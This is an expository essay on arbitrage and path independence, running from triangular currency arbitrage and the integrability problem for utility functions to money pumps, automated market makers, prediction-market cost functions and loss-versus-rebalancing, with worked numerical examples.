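Cross and colleagues study a model with dollars, euros, pounds and yen. Each currency has its own trader, who at first knows only the rates that involve that currency. When a trader learns of another rate and finds that an indirect trade pays more than the direct one, the direct rate changes to match. There are 24 such corrections, and the outcome depends on the order in which the traders discover them.

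Suppose the rates are consistent until the dollar starts to buy 1% more euros than it should. The two triangles that contain the dollar-euro rate are now wrong, and reversing the change would repair both. But the pound trader may notice first that pounds buy more euros through dollars than directly, and have the pound-euro rate raised to match. This repairs the dollar-euro-pound triangle but breaks the euro-pound-yen triangle, so two triangles are still wrong.

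The corrections can continue forever without making the rates consistent. Cross and colleagues construct a sequence of 24 corrections, each profitable for the trader who makes it, that returns every rate to its starting value, so the traders can repeat it indefinitely.

Other sequences do end with consistent rates, but these can be far from the original ones. For instance, someone who controlled the order in which traders received information could use the initial 1% error to halve the pound's value against all three other currencies, in at most 216 corrections by the paper's formula. *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* (Cross and Kozyakin, 2012) shows that with five or more currencies, the rates can diverge faster than exponentially.

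Some evidence supports the assumption that traders know their own currency best. Until December 1994, the Tokyo currency market closed for lunch, and a study cited by Cross and colleagues found that foreign quotes for the yen tended to lag behind Tokyo's just before the break. The rest of the model is less realistic. It has no spreads, which would make many of the small corrections unprofitable, and each correction changes one rate by the full amount, whereas an arbitrageur who trades around a loop affects all three rates. The results also concern specially chosen sequences and don't show that traders would follow them by chance. The tiny deviations in actual markets suggest that traders rarely do. The model does establish that profitable corrections alone don't guarantee consistent rates when traders make them one after another.

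### How payments determine the rates

Cournot used the debts between cities to determine the rates that the loop condition does not fix. In *Exchange Rates and the Matrix-Tree Theorem*, the mathematician Norman Biggs proves the general result that, given the cash flows in a network of countries, only one arbitrage-free set of rates balances every country's payments.

To see how this works, suppose that each country pays the others in its own currency. Requiring each country's payments and receipts to have equal value gives one equation for each country i:

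p(i) × (total paid by i) = the sum, over every other country j, of p(j) × (amount paid by j to i)

With n countries there are n equations, but one follows from the rest because every payment is someone else's receipt. The remaining n − 1 equations determine the n − 1 independent exchange rates, provided chains of payments lead from every country to every other.

Suppose that each year the United States pays Japan 120 billion dollars, Japan pays the euro area 12,000 billion yen, and the euro area pays the United States 100 billion euros. Each pays one partner and receives from the other, so no two have balanced payments with each other. But each has balanced payments overall if the three sums have equal value, which makes a dollar worth 100 yen and a euro worth 120 yen. If American payments to Japan rise to 132 billion dollars and the other payments stay the same, the dollar falls to about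 91 yen.

The matrix-tree theorem, a result about networks, gives the prices directly. To find a currency's price, choose one outgoing payment for every other country so that following the payments from any starting point leads to the country whose currency it is. These payments form a spanning tree. Multiply the amounts in the tree, and if there are several such trees, add their products. In the example, each currency has only one:

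- The dollar's tree contains the payments from Japan to the euro area and from the euro area to the United States, so its price is 12,000 × 100 = 1,200,000.
- The euro's tree contains the payments from the United States to Japan and from Japan to the euro area, so its price is 120 × 12,000 = 1,440,000.
- The yen's tree contains the payments from the euro area to the United States and from the United States to Japan, so its price is 100 × 120 = 12,000.

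Dividing by the yen's price gives 100 yen for a dollar and 120 for a euro, as before.

The result takes the payments as given, but they depend on the exchange rates. A cheaper yen, for example, may lead foreigners to buy more from Japan. To predict the rates, one would also need to know how people change their spending when prices change.

### A common price list without a common goal

Arbitrage keeps some exchange rates consistent, but banks calculate many others from dollar rates, which makes them consistent automatically. According to Macmillan, the 164 currencies in use when the chapter was written would form 13,366 pairs, but very few of these trade directly. Someone changing Kenyan shillings into Paraguayan guaraníes usually goes through dollars, at a rate calculated from the two currencies' dollar rates. Arbitrage matters more for pairs such as the euro and the yen, which have active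 markets of their own.

In those markets, a common price list can emerge although nobody sets out to create one. The arbitrageur wants to end up with more euros, the dealer wants to earn the spread, and an importer wants to pay a bill. Arbitrageurs profit from inconsistencies, so removing all of them would work against the arbitrageurs. Cross and Kozyakin cite a paradox that the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1976. If arbitrage opportunities never appeared, traders would have no reason to watch for them, and inconsistencies could return. The rates stay close to a single price list because individual traders profit from the exceptions, even though the market as a whole pursues no goal. This doesn't settle whether a market also has a utility function.

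## Rates that change with what the trader holds

When an agent's trade-off rates change with every trade, the theorem about fixed rates still applies at each set of holdings and gives a price list there. It does not constrain how the price lists at different holdings relate to each other.

### Two potentials

An agent owns biscuits, cups of tea and dollars. At its present holdings, it is just willing to swap one cup for two biscuits, one biscuit for one dollar, or one cup for two dollars. Trading cups for biscuits, biscuits for dollars and dollars back for cups gains nothing, so the loop condition holds and the rates come from a price list, with prices of 1 for a biscuit, 2 for a cup and 1 for a dollar. The logarithms of these prices form a potential, which assigns a number to each good.

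If the agent were willing to sell tea at $1.80 a cup, with the other two rates unchanged, a dealer could profit from a loop of tiny trades, like the traveller with three currencies. The agent's holdings would hardly change, so changing rates couldn't explain its loss.

A utility function is another kind of potential. It assigns a number to each set of holdings, and the agent's prices are proportional to the function's slopes. The relevant loops here pass through different sets of holdings. For example, the agent might gain a biscuit, gain a cup, give up the biscuit and then give up the cup, and its price list can change at every step. The agent can lose on this loop even if each price list is consistent.

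According to Hosoya, economists before the 1870s described consumers through price lists of this sort. A consumer had a subjective value for each good, given what they held, and kept trading until the ratios of these values matched market prices. Carl Menger then showed that marginal utilities could serve as the subjective values. Every smooth utility function therefore yields a field of trade-off rates, with a price list for each possible set of holdings. Not every such field comes from a utility function, and the rest of the mathematics concerns which ones do.

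### Adding up value along a path

One can value each small change in holdings at the agent's prices at that moment and add up these values along a path. For two goods in quantities x and y, with prices p₁ and p₂, the total is the line integral ∫(p₁ dx + p₂ dy), the same calculation that gives the work done by a force.

To test whether this total depends on the path, we can compare two routes across a tiny rectangle. The agent gains good 1 and then good 2 on the first route, and gains them in the opposite order on the second. On the first route, the agent already has the extra good 1 when it values good 2, which changes the price of good 2 by ∂p₂/∂x per unit of good 1. On the second, the extra good 2 changes the price of good 1 by ∂p₁/∂y per unit of good 2. The totals agree only if these two derivatives are equal, so an extra biscuit must change the price of tea by as much as an extra cup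 of tea changes the price of biscuits.

The difference between the two derivatives is the curl, which measures how strongly the field circulates at that point. Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, states that for any number of goods, the line integral is path-independent exactly when the cross-derivatives are equal for every pair of goods. This equivalence requires a space without holes.

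The utility function U = xy shows why this test is too strict for trade-off rates. Its slopes are (y, x). The first slope rises by 1 for each extra unit of good 2, and the second rises by 1 for each extra unit of good 1, so the slopes pass. With good 1 as the unit of account, the same trade-off rates are written as the prices (1, x/y). The price of good 1 never changes, but the price of good 2 rises by 1/y for each extra unit of good 1, so the prices fail. This mismatch is the curl behind the apple and banana loop in the introduction.

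Multiplying both prices by y turns (1, x/y) back into (y, x), which passes the test. Mathematicians call such a multiplier an integrating factor. Here y is the marginal utility of good 1, so multiplying by it converts values from units of good 1, whose worth to the agent changes with its holdings, into units of utility. Other factors also work, such as 1/x, which gives (1/x, 1/y). These are the slopes of ln x + ln y, which ranks holdings in the same order as xy.

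A field p of prices comes from a utility function u if λp equals the gradient of u for some positive integrating factor λ. Having no curl is sufficient, because then λ = 1 works, but it isn't necessary. Removing all the curl from preferences to make them consistent can therefore change preferences that already had a utility function, unless the lengths of the price vectors carry information as well as their directions.

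Heat is the standard example in physics. The heat a gas absorbs between two states depends on the path it takes. If the change is reversible, dividing each small amount of heat by the temperature at which it enters and adding up the results gives the change in entropy, which depends only on the two states. *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian theorem* notes that Constantin Carathéodory's version of the second law of thermodynamics has the same mathematical form as the economists' condition.

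### From indifference curves to surfaces

With two goods, the exactly fair trades at any point lie along a line with slope −p₁/p₂. Following that line, and adjusting direction as the rates change, traces an indifference curve. If the rates vary smoothly, only one such curve passes through each point, so the curves can't cross. If both goods are always worth something to the agent, every curve slopes downwards.

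A utility function then only has to number the curves. It can number each one by where it meets a ray from the origin. With U = xy and the ray x = y, an agent with two apples and eight bananas can make fair trades along the curve xy = 16 until it has four of each, so its original holdings get the number 4. This numbering is √(xy), which ranks holdings in the same order as xy. None of this required testing the rates, but their smoothness does matter. Hosoya notes that if the rates are merely continuous, several candidate indifference curves may pass through one point.

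With three goods, the fair trades at a point form a small plane. A utility function requires these planes to fit together into surfaces, which is not always possible. When they don't fit, an agent can make a series of trades that are all exactly fair by its own rates and end up with the same amounts of two goods and less of the third. Similarly, a driver who goes once around a spiral ramp in a car park ends up on a different floor, even though each stretch is nearly level.

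### A money pump with three goods

Suppose the agent has x biscuits, y cups of tea and z dollars, and that its prices are p = (1, 1 + x, 1). A biscuit is always worth a dollar to it. A cup of tea is worth a dollar on its own, and a dollar more for every biscuit it has. A dealer offers four trades, all at the agent's own prices:

| Biscuits and cups before the trade | Trade | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|
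| 0 and 0 | Agent buys a biscuit | −1 |
| 1 and 0 | Agent buys a cup of tea | −2 |
| 1 and 1 | Agent sells the biscuit | +1 |
| 0 and 1 | Agent sells the cup of tea | +1 |

On a graph with biscuits on the horizontal axis and tea on the vertical axis, the agent has moved counterclockwise around a unit square. It ends with the same amounts of biscuits and tea it started with but one dollar less, even though its rates at each corner came from a valid price list.

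The agent loses money because its price for tea depends on how many biscuits it has, but its price for biscuits doesn't depend on how much tea it has. It pays extra for tea because it has a biscuit, but when it sells the biscuit, it doesn't charge for the value that the tea loses. With prices of (1 + y, 1 + x, 1), it would charge 2 dollars for the biscuit in the third trade and break even. These prices are the slopes of the utility function x + y + xy + z.

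The agent is indifferent to each of the four trades, but if the dealer adds 10 cents to every offer, the agent prefers each trade to not trading and still finishes 60 cents down. The agent would gain a dollar going clockwise, so the dealer must choose the direction. Like the stamp dealer's pump, this one works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead.

The agent loses much less on smaller loops because the loss is proportional to the area. A square with sides of a tenth of a unit costs the agent one cent. But a margin on each trade is proportional to the length of the sides. If the agent insisted on a profit of 10% of the dollar value of every trade, the dealer would no longer profit from squares with sides below about 0.44, but would still profit from the unit square. A spread can therefore prevent a dealer from exploiting this kind of inconsistency through small trades, but not through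 large ones.

### The Frobenius condition

With three goods, the curl has three components, one for each pair of goods:

curl p = (∂p₃/∂y − ∂p₂/∂z, ∂p₁/∂z − ∂p₃/∂x, ∂p₂/∂x − ∂p₁/∂y)

The Frobenius condition is p · curl p = 0, which means that multiplying each component of the curl by the matching price and adding the products must give zero. For the tea drinker, the curl is (0, 0, 1) and the sum is 1, so the condition fails.

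To see why a utility function requires it, suppose that λp equals the slopes of u. Slopes have no curl, so the product rule gives

0 = curl(λp) = λ curl p + ∇λ × p,

where ∇λ is the vector of slopes of λ. The last term is perpendicular to p, so it drops out when we multiply through by p. This leaves λ(p · curl p) = 0, and λ is never zero. The geometry is simple too. Fair trades lie in the plane perpendicular to p, and p · curl p measures only the circulation within that plane. Any other circulation comes from the choice of units.

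With two goods, the curl points entirely along the third axis and p has no component there, so the condition holds automatically.

If good 3 serves as money, the prices are (a, b, 1) and the condition becomes

∂b/∂x − a ∂b/∂z = ∂a/∂y − b ∂a/∂z.

The left side is the change in the price of good 2 when the agent gains a little of good 1 and pays the fair price for it. The right side is the same change with the two goods swapped. The agent's rates are consistent when the two sides are equal. For U = xyz, for example, the prices in terms of good 3 are a = z/x and b = z/y. They have curl, since both rise with z, but each side of the equation equals −z/(xy). Paying for either good leaves the agent with less of good 3, which lowers the price of the other good by the same amount in both cases.

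With n goods, the same comparison applies to every pair of non-money goods, which gives (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 conditions at each set of holdings. Ten goods give 36 conditions, the same as the number of dollar triangles to check in a market of ten currencies. Few fields satisfy all the conditions because each one is an exact equation.

Frobenius' theorem gives the converse. If the condition holds everywhere and the rates vary smoothly, every point has a neighbourhood in which a utility function exists. Gerard Debreu found rates with continuous first derivatives for which no utility function has continuous second derivatives. In *An Equivalence Result on the Order of Differentiability in Frobenius' Theorem*, Hosoya (2025) shows that the indifference surfaces still have continuous second derivatives, so smoothness is lost only in assigning utility numbers to the surfaces.

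### When the worth of money stays constant

The tea drinker's prices don't depend on how many dollars it has. Whenever a and b don't depend on z, the terms with ∂/∂z vanish and the Frobenius condition reduces to ∂b/∂x = ∂a/∂y. In this case, having no curl is necessary as well as sufficient. The prices then come from a utility function v(x, y) + z, in which every additional dollar adds the same amount of utility. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

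*The “Integrability Problem”* (Border, 2003) gives an example in which a buyer purchases 10 − 5p units of a good at price p, whatever their income. When the buyer has x units, another is worth (10 − x)/5 dollars. Adding up these values gives the utility function z − (10 − x)²/10, up to a constant, where z is the money the buyer has left. The first five units are worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 dollars in total, however rich the buyer is.

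Here the numbers rank holdings and also measure how much money the agent would pay to move from one set of goods to another, so it makes sense to add them up around a loop. The assumption is plausible for a box of biscuits, because buying one hardly affects what anyone can spend on other things, but much less plausible for a house.

### Holes in the space of holdings

The Frobenius condition concerns only the immediate surroundings of each point. Suppose some rule forbids the agent to hold about five biscuits together with about five cups of tea, so that the point (x, y) must stay at least a distance of 1 from (5, 5). Let r be its distance from there, and let the agent's dollar prices be

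a = 2 − (y − 5)/r² for a biscuit and b = 2 + (x − 5)/r² for a cup of tea.

Both prices are always between 1 and 3 dollars. Their cross-derivatives are equal at every permitted point, so the agent passes the test. A loop of fair trades that doesn't surround the forbidden region costs the agent nothing. But every loop that goes counterclockwise once around the region costs it 2π dollars, or about $6.28.

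A utility function exists near any permitted holdings, but no single function covers them all. Any smooth extension of these positive prices across the hole would violate the Frobenius condition somewhere inside it. Establishing that a single utility function exists therefore requires checking one loop around each such hole, as well as the local condition.

If the agent can hold any positive amounts of the goods, the set of possible holdings has no holes. Hosoya proves that the local condition then guarantees a utility function for all holdings, provided the rates are smooth and never give a good a negative value. With only two goods, both of which the agent always wants, a utility function exists even if the set has a hole, because one can assign invented positive prices inside the hole and then apply the two-good result to the whole space.

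The whirlpool from the introduction is different because its arrows sometimes point towards less of a good. Dividing each arrow by the square of its distance from the centre removes the curl everywhere except at the centre, but one circuit around that point still yields 2π.

### A utility function without a maximiser

Matching an agent's rates to the slopes of a utility function doesn't ensure that it ends up with the best holdings it can afford. Hosoya gives the example of an agent whose prices equal the quantities it holds, p = (x, y). These prices are the slopes of (x² + y²)/2, so no loop of trades can pump the agent. If it has 2 dollars to spend and each good costs a dollar, its trade-off rate matches the market's at one unit of each. But that is the worst way to spend the 2 dollars, because it gives a utility of 1, while two units of either good alone give 2.

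An agent of this type values a good more as it gets more of it, so it has no reason to stop trading where its rates match the market's. Economists rule this out by adding a condition that makes indifference curves bend the usual way, so that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either one. Hurwicz and Richter show that the absence of improving loops doesn't imply even the weak axiom of revealed preference, a basic rule against choosing bundle A when B is affordable and then choosing B when A is affordable.

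If the agent knows only its current rates, it must search by making one improvement after another. Hosoya proves that it will reliably settle at the right point, whichever improvements it picks, exactly when the agent's rates satisfy both conditions. Here, "reliably" means that the process settles there if it starts close enough, or if it never drifts towards the edge of the space. Deissenberg (1992), in *Limit cycles in local preference optimization*, found that a consumer with circular preferences may instead cycle forever. Always moving in the direction of fastest improvement prevents such cycles, but taking whatever acceptable trade comes along does not.

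### From Antonelli to Samuelson

In economics, the integrability problem is the question of when a person's demand can be derived from a utility function. Giovanni Battista Antonelli posed it in 1886 and, according to Suda, clearly stated the condition for a solution, but his monograph had little influence for decades. Irving Fisher formulated the problem again in 1892 and at first thought it had no solution, as SaifAlNasr recounts in a 2016 thesis.

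Vilfredo Pareto worked on the problem in the same years. Later economists accused him of a basic error because he required equal cross-derivatives even for two goods, where a utility function exists without any condition. Suda offers a more charitable reading, in which the critics mistook Pareto's answer to one question for his answer to another. In 1892 Pareto believed that marginal utilities had definite sizes and could be added up to get total utility, and that sum depends on the path unless the cross-derivatives are equal. When he later treated utility as only a ranking, he correctly wrote that two goods need no condition.

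In a 1906 review of Pareto's *Manuale*, the mathematician Vito Volterra pointed out that its appendix assumed an integrating factor always exists, which can be false with three goods. Pareto responded by trying to build a theory of the consumer that didn't need one, and he connected the missing condition with the order in which people consume things. Someone may enjoy soup before dessert more than dessert before soup. But the order of eating is not the order of trading, and an agent can lose on a loop of trades before it has eaten anything. According to Hosoya, Paul Samuelson implicitly criticised Pareto's idea in 1950.

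Confusion between the two conditions continued after Pareto. In *More Heat than Light*, the historian of economics Philip Mirowski argued that economists had copied utility from potential energy and so inherited path-independence and conservation laws that make no economic sense. Hands (1992), in *More Light and Less Heat*, accepts much of the history but replies that the usual integrability condition is too weak to make prices the slopes of a potential. That would require the prices to have equal cross-derivatives, a condition Hands describes as testable and false. The usual condition allows for an integrating factor.

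In 1946, Jean Ville replaced the equation with his condition on loops of improving trades. Gardes and Garrouste (2004), in *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*, credit him with a general one-page proof that preceded Hendrik Houthakker's better-known one, and say that Ville's proof was largely ignored in the literature.

Samuelson gave the condition a similar meaning in 1950 with his example of an "easily cheated" consumer. Hosoya has since shown that the example extends to all smooth rates that violate Ville's condition and never count a good as harmful. A dealer can always construct a three-stage sequence of trades that the agent considers improvements but that leaves the agent with proportionally less of everything. Samuelson fully proved integrability only for two goods, and SaifAlNasr describes his argument for the general case as far from rigorous.

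### Starting from what people buy

Nobody can directly observe a shopper's trade-off rates at every possible set of holdings. Purchases at different prices and incomes are easier to observe, and Eugen Slutsky derived a condition on them in 1915. Suppose the price of butter rises by one cent and the shopper gets just enough extra income to afford their old purchases. Their purchases of bread may change. If their choices maximize a utility function, a one-cent rise in the price of bread, compensated in the same way, must change their purchases of butter by the same amount.

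Samuelson linked this symmetry to Antonelli's condition on trade-off rates. When demand and the rates vary smoothly, the two tables of effects are essentially inverses, so if one is symmetric, so is the other.

In 1971, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa used Slutsky's condition to find the income that would leave a shopper equally well off at other prices. *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (2022) calls this the direct approach because it works from demand without first recovering trade-off rates. If a price rises by one cent, the shopper needs one extra cent for each unit they buy, so the required income changes with each price at a rate equal to the quantity demanded. Adding up these changes from one set of prices to another gives a line integral again, this time through prices, and Slutsky's symmetry makes it independent of the path.

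Suppose a shopper always spends half their income on tea and half on biscuits. Biscuits cost a dollar, and only the price of tea, p, changes. The income μ needed to keep the shopper equally well off satisfies dμ/dp = μ/(2p), so μ is proportional to √p. A shopper with 100 dollars when tea costs 4 dollars is therefore as well off as one with 50 dollars when tea costs 1 dollar. The equivalent income at a tea price of 1 dollar can serve as a utility. For a shopper who buys x units of tea and y of biscuits, it equals 2√(xy), so it ranks bundles the same way as U = xy.

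According to Border, besides symmetry, the theorem assumes that the shopper spends all their income and that demand is differentiable and responds to income within certain bounds. It also assumes that a compensated rise in a good's price never increases purchases of that good, a requirement that extends to combinations of goods. These assumptions free the theorem from Frobenius' restriction to a small neighbourhood. Its utility function covers every bundle that the shopper would buy at some prices and income, but not necessarily others. SaifAlNasr presents this as a shortcoming and describes a later amendment.

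### Does the condition have observable meaning?

Samuelson wrote in 1947 that no one would find Slutsky's symmetry without mathematics, and a standard 1995 graduate textbook still called it hard to interpret. Hurwicz and Richter thought Ville's loops had solved this problem.

Aguiar and Serrano (2022), in *Slutsky Matrix Symmetry*, regard Ville's condition as a technical restriction. Buying one bundle when another was cheaper reveals a preference, but a continuous path contains no such separate comparisons. This objection is weaker than it seems, because if every step on a smooth loop is an improvement, we can divide the loop into steps short enough that each is an ordinary purchase of this kind. The finite list of purchases then reveals a cycle. However, the list may be long, and someone has to find the right loop.

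Their alternative uses paths of price changes. At each stage the shopper receives enough money to afford the original purchases, and the total compensation should not depend on the order in which prices change. They prove that this condition is equivalent to symmetry. They also apply it to a shopper who only partly notices price changes and normally spends half their income on each of two goods. Symmetry at the usual prices holds if the shopper is equally inattentive to both prices, but fails if the shopper is more attentive to one.

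Symmetry therefore doesn't prove good judgement. In another of Aguiar and Serrano's examples, a shopper spends their income on quantities proportional to prices, and so buys more of whatever is more expensive. This shopper's demand is symmetric, and it is the same as the demand of Hosoya's agent with prices (x, y), who stops at the worst affordable bundle.

Economists have nevertheless made the condition testable. Aguiar and Serrano cite a statistical test that Haag, Hoderlein and Pendakur applied in 2009 to household spending, and tests on finite lists of choices don't need a smooth demand function. Hands (2012), in *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes*, reports that the profession regarded integrability as a success. The result for a whole market was much less welcome, because even if every shopper maximises a utility function, their combined demand has to satisfy almost none of the conditions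 that each shopper's demand satisfies.

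## Trading programs built on a potential function

An automated market maker is a program that holds reserves of two or more goods and trades with anyone at rates it calculates from those reserves. The tea drinker in the last section lost a dollar because its prices at different holdings were inconsistent. Designers of these programs avoid such losses by choosing a function of the reserves first and deriving the rates from it. In the most common design, the constant-function market maker, the program accepts exactly those trades that leave the function's value unchanged.

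Most of these programs trade digital tokens on blockchains, which are public ledgers that can also run code. *Not All LPs Are Equal* (Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uniswap, one family of these programs, has handled more than $4.4 trillion in trades.

### The constant-product rule

Version 2 of Uniswap keeps the product of two reserves constant, apart from a fee. Suppose a program without fees holds 100 X and 400 Y, which gives a product of 40,000. A trader who deposits 25 X raises the X reserve to 125. The Y reserve must fall to 40,000/125 = 320, so the trader receives 80 Y.

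Splitting the trade does not change the total. The first 10 X bring 36.36 Y and the next 15 X bring 43.64 Y, which again makes 80 Y. If the trader then deposits the 80 Y, the program returns the 25 X and is back to its original reserves. Any series of trades that restores one reserve also restores the other, so no loop of trades can drain the program.

The rate for a very small trade is the ratio of the reserves. It starts at 400/100 = 4 Y per X and ends at 320/125 = 2.56. The trader receives an average of 3.2 Y for each of the 25 X.

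The curve xy = 40,000 is also an indifference curve of U = xy, the utility function of the agent with apples and bananas. An agent with that utility function and the program's reserves would be indifferent to every trade the program accepts, and its trade-off rate would equal the program's rate.

With two goods, smooth positive exchange rates always come from some utility function. Starting from a function matters more with three or more tokens, because rates that a programmer chose separately would almost certainly fail the Frobenius condition. A program that keeps xyz constant satisfies the condition automatically.

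### Deriving the function from path independence

One can also start from path independence and derive the potential function. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if a certain event happens, so a share's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, consider a program that sells such shares. They require a bundle of shares to cost the same however a trader splits up the purchase.

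This condition alone implies that the program has a cost function C. If traders already hold the bundle q, buying a further bundle r costs C(q + r) − C(q). We can define C(q) as the cost of buying q when the market opens, much as the surveyor on the hillside assigned heights. Buying q and then r must cost as much as buying both at once, so r costs the difference.

A popular cost function, due to the economist Robin Hanson, is C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders hold. The constant b controls how quickly prices change. With b = 100 and no shares sold so far, a trader can make the same kind of loop that cost the tea drinker a dollar:

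| Trade | Trader's payment |
|---|---|
| Buys 50 "yes" shares | $28.09 |
| Buys 50 "no" shares | $21.91 |
| Sells 50 "yes" shares | −$21.91 |
| Sells 50 "no" shares | −$28.09 |

The loop costs nothing. After the first two trades, the trader has paid exactly $50 for 50 pairs of shares, and each pair is certain to pay $1.

Path independence doesn't prevent every sure gain. Cotton (2026), in *Non-Convex Market Makers*, gives the example of a program that buys and sells shares for $100 each, though each share can pay at most $1. A trader who buys shares and sells them back breaks even, but anyone can sell the program shares for $100 each and owe at most $1 on each. Cotton proves that a path-independent program offers no sure gain exactly when the average price per share of every possible trade lies within the range of possible payoffs.

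Abernethy and colleagues also require that buying a bundle never lowers its price, which makes the cost function convex, and that traders can move the prices to match any belief. In a market with one share for each outcome, the possible prices are then exactly the possible sets of probabilities. Cotton points out that convexity ensures only that prices respond sensibly to demand, and that a program without it can still be free of sure gains.

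Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, derive a similar result for programs that exchange goods without using cash. They assume that:

- traders can exchange any bundle for some amount of any other;
- the program never offers a trade that is plainly worse for the trader than another on offer;
- traders can always combine two successive trades into one.

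A set of reserves is reachable if some series of trades leads to it from the starting reserves. By the last assumption, a single trade also leads there. If one reachable set contains more of some good than a second reachable set, it must contain less of another good. Otherwise, the trade leading to the first set would be plainly worse for the trader than the trade leading to the second.

Suppose that reserves A and B are both reachable and that the program is at A. A trader can deposit the amounts by which B exceeds A and receive some multiple of the amounts by which B falls short of A. The multiple must be one, because otherwise the program would reach reserves plainly larger or smaller than B, which is impossible. The program can therefore move between any two reachable reserves in one trade, and a function that takes one value on all reachable reserves and a different value elsewhere describes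 its behaviour completely.

Such a function can be crude, such as one that equals 0 on the set and 1 everywhere else. Frongillo and colleagues show that if repeating a trade never gives the trader a better rate, one can choose an increasing, concave function, whose indifference curves have the usual convex shape.

They also prove that such programs are equivalent to cost-function prediction markets. A bundle of one share in each possible outcome is worth exactly $1, so it can replace cash. Suppose X pays $1 if an event happens and Y pays $1 if it doesn't. With reserves of 100 X and 400 Y, the constant-product rule prices X at 400/(100 + 400) = 80 cents, which implies an 80% probability that the event happens. After a trader deposits 25 X, the probability falls to about 72%.

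### How far the program resembles an agent

In *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) study a program that charges no fees and trades two goods with two people who have no other market. They interpret the function that the program keeps constant as its utility. Under their assumptions, neither person can gain from another trade if and only if the program's rate equals both people's trade-off rates, so in equilibrium the program looks like a third consumer.

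The program differs from a consumer in that its trades never increase its utility, so any gains from trade go to the people trading with it. It also waits for others to propose trades, and the order of their trades affects what each person gets. In one of the paper's examples, two people have preferences given by U = xy. One starts with 9 X and 1 Y, the other with 1 X and 9 Y, and the program has 100 of each good. The two people take turns making the best trade available. In the limit, the program has its original reserves again, but the person who went first has about 4.93 of each good and the other has about 5.07. A different series of trades would give each person 5 of both.

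Each trade changes the rate that the next person faces, so the program's path independence doesn't extend to the people who use it. Huang and colleagues prove that a single utility function reproduces two people's combined behaviour from every starting point only if they have the same preferences and their trade-off rates depend only on the ratio of the two goods they hold.

A trader can sometimes drain value from two programs together even when neither can be drained alone. Suppose one constant-product program holds 100 X and 400 Y and another holds 125 X and 320 Y. A trader can buy 12.5 X from the second for 35.56 Y and sell it to the first for 44.44 Y, gaining 8.89 Y. Both programs then have the same rate, so no further profit is possible from trading between them.

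Devorsetz and Herlihy propose that the programs exchange reserves directly before a trader can do this. If the second program sends 12.5 X to the first in return for 40 Y, each then has 112.5 X and 360 Y. Their rates are equal again, but the product of each program's reserves has risen from 40,000 to 40,500. In any network with an arbitrage opportunity, some rearrangement of this kind removes the opportunity and improves at least one program's reserves, as measured by its own function, without worsening any other's.

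### Fees make the path matter

Version 2 of Uniswap charges a fee of 0.3%. The program ignores this share of each deposit when calculating the payout, but adds it to the reserves. With reserves of 100 X and 400 Y, a deposit of 25 X now brings 79.81 Y, and depositing that Y brings back only 24.88 X. The reserves end up with 0.12 X more than before, so the product has increased. Splitting the first deposit into 10 X and 15 X gives the trader about 0.01 Y less.

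The fee acts as a spread, so traders now lose money on round trips. As Cotton explains, a path-independent program has no other way to profit from volume, because without the fee it refunds every round trip in full. It needs this income to cover its losses to better-informed traders.

### Losing without a loop

Suppose the program holds 100 X and 400 Y, and its rate matches the outside price of 4 Y per X. The outside price then falls to 2.56 Y. The program doesn't receive outside prices, so it still offers almost 4 Y for the first X deposited. Without fees, arbitrageurs deposit X until the program's rate matches the outside price, which happens after 25 X. They buy the 25 X outside for 64 Y, receive 80 Y from the program and keep the 16 Y difference.

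The reserves are now 125 X and 320 Y, worth 125 × 2.56 + 320 = 640 Y at the new price. Untouched holdings of 100 X and 400 Y would be worth 656 Y. The product of the reserves is still 40,000, so the utility function U = xy does not reflect this loss.

*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) compares the program to a consumer who wants to stay on an indifference curve as cheaply as possible. At the new price, the cheapest reserves on the curve xy = 40,000 are worth 640 Y. A consumer with the original holdings could trade for these reserves and have 16 Y left over while remaining on the same curve, but the program gives that 16 Y to the arbitrageurs.

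If the outside price returns to 4, arbitrageurs deposit 80 Y, take out 25 X and sell them for 100 Y. The reserves are back to 100 X and 400 Y, the same as untouched holdings, which is why the industry calls the earlier shortfall "impermanent loss". Milionis and colleagues argue that the comparison with untouched holdings is misleading. The arbitrageurs made 16 Y when the price fell and 20 Y when it rose. An investor who made the program's trades at outside prices would have bought 25 X for 64 Y, sold them for 100 Y, and finished with 36 Y more than the program.

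The program's reserves are the same after the loop as before, so no function of them can measure the 36 Y of profit it missed. A money pump would instead have left the program with less than it started with.

Programs that run prediction markets have a similar weakness. If traders know that an event will happen, they can buy "yes" shares until the price is close to $1. With Hanson's cost function and b = 100, the program can then lose up to 100 ln 2, or $69.31. Abernethy and colleagues bound such losses for a wide class of cost functions, and show that a program whose prices move less in response to each trade must risk a larger loss.

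### The size of the loss

Milionis and colleagues use "loss-versus-rebalancing" for the program's shortfall relative to trading at outside prices. When the outside price P changes by a small amount dP, the program trades an amount dx at an average price halfway between the old and new prices, so it loses dx × dP/2 to arbitrageurs. A constant-product program holds L/√P of X, where L² is the product of its reserves, so the size of dx is about L dP/(2P^(3/2)). The reserves are worth 2L√P, so the loss as a share of their value is (dP/P)²/8.

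Rises and falls in the price both cause losses, which add up over time. If σ² is the variance of the price's daily percentage changes, the average loss is σ²/8 a day. With daily volatility of 5%, this is 3.125 basis points a day, or about 11% over a year.

Fees bring in income and reduce the loss, because arbitrageurs ignore price differences too small to cover the fee. *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers* (2026) gives a formula that scales the loss rate by the probability that an arbitrage trade is worth making.

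In *From Impermanent Loss to Sustainable Gain* (2026), researchers set up two programs with $3,000 each on a blockchain and allowed only their own arbitrage bot to trade with them. The program without a fee fell up to 19 MATIC (the blockchain's token) behind untouched holdings, while the bot's profit peaked at 45 MATIC. Arbitrage profit also exceeds the shortfall in the worked example, because arbitrageurs earn on every price movement but the shortfall shrinks when prices return.

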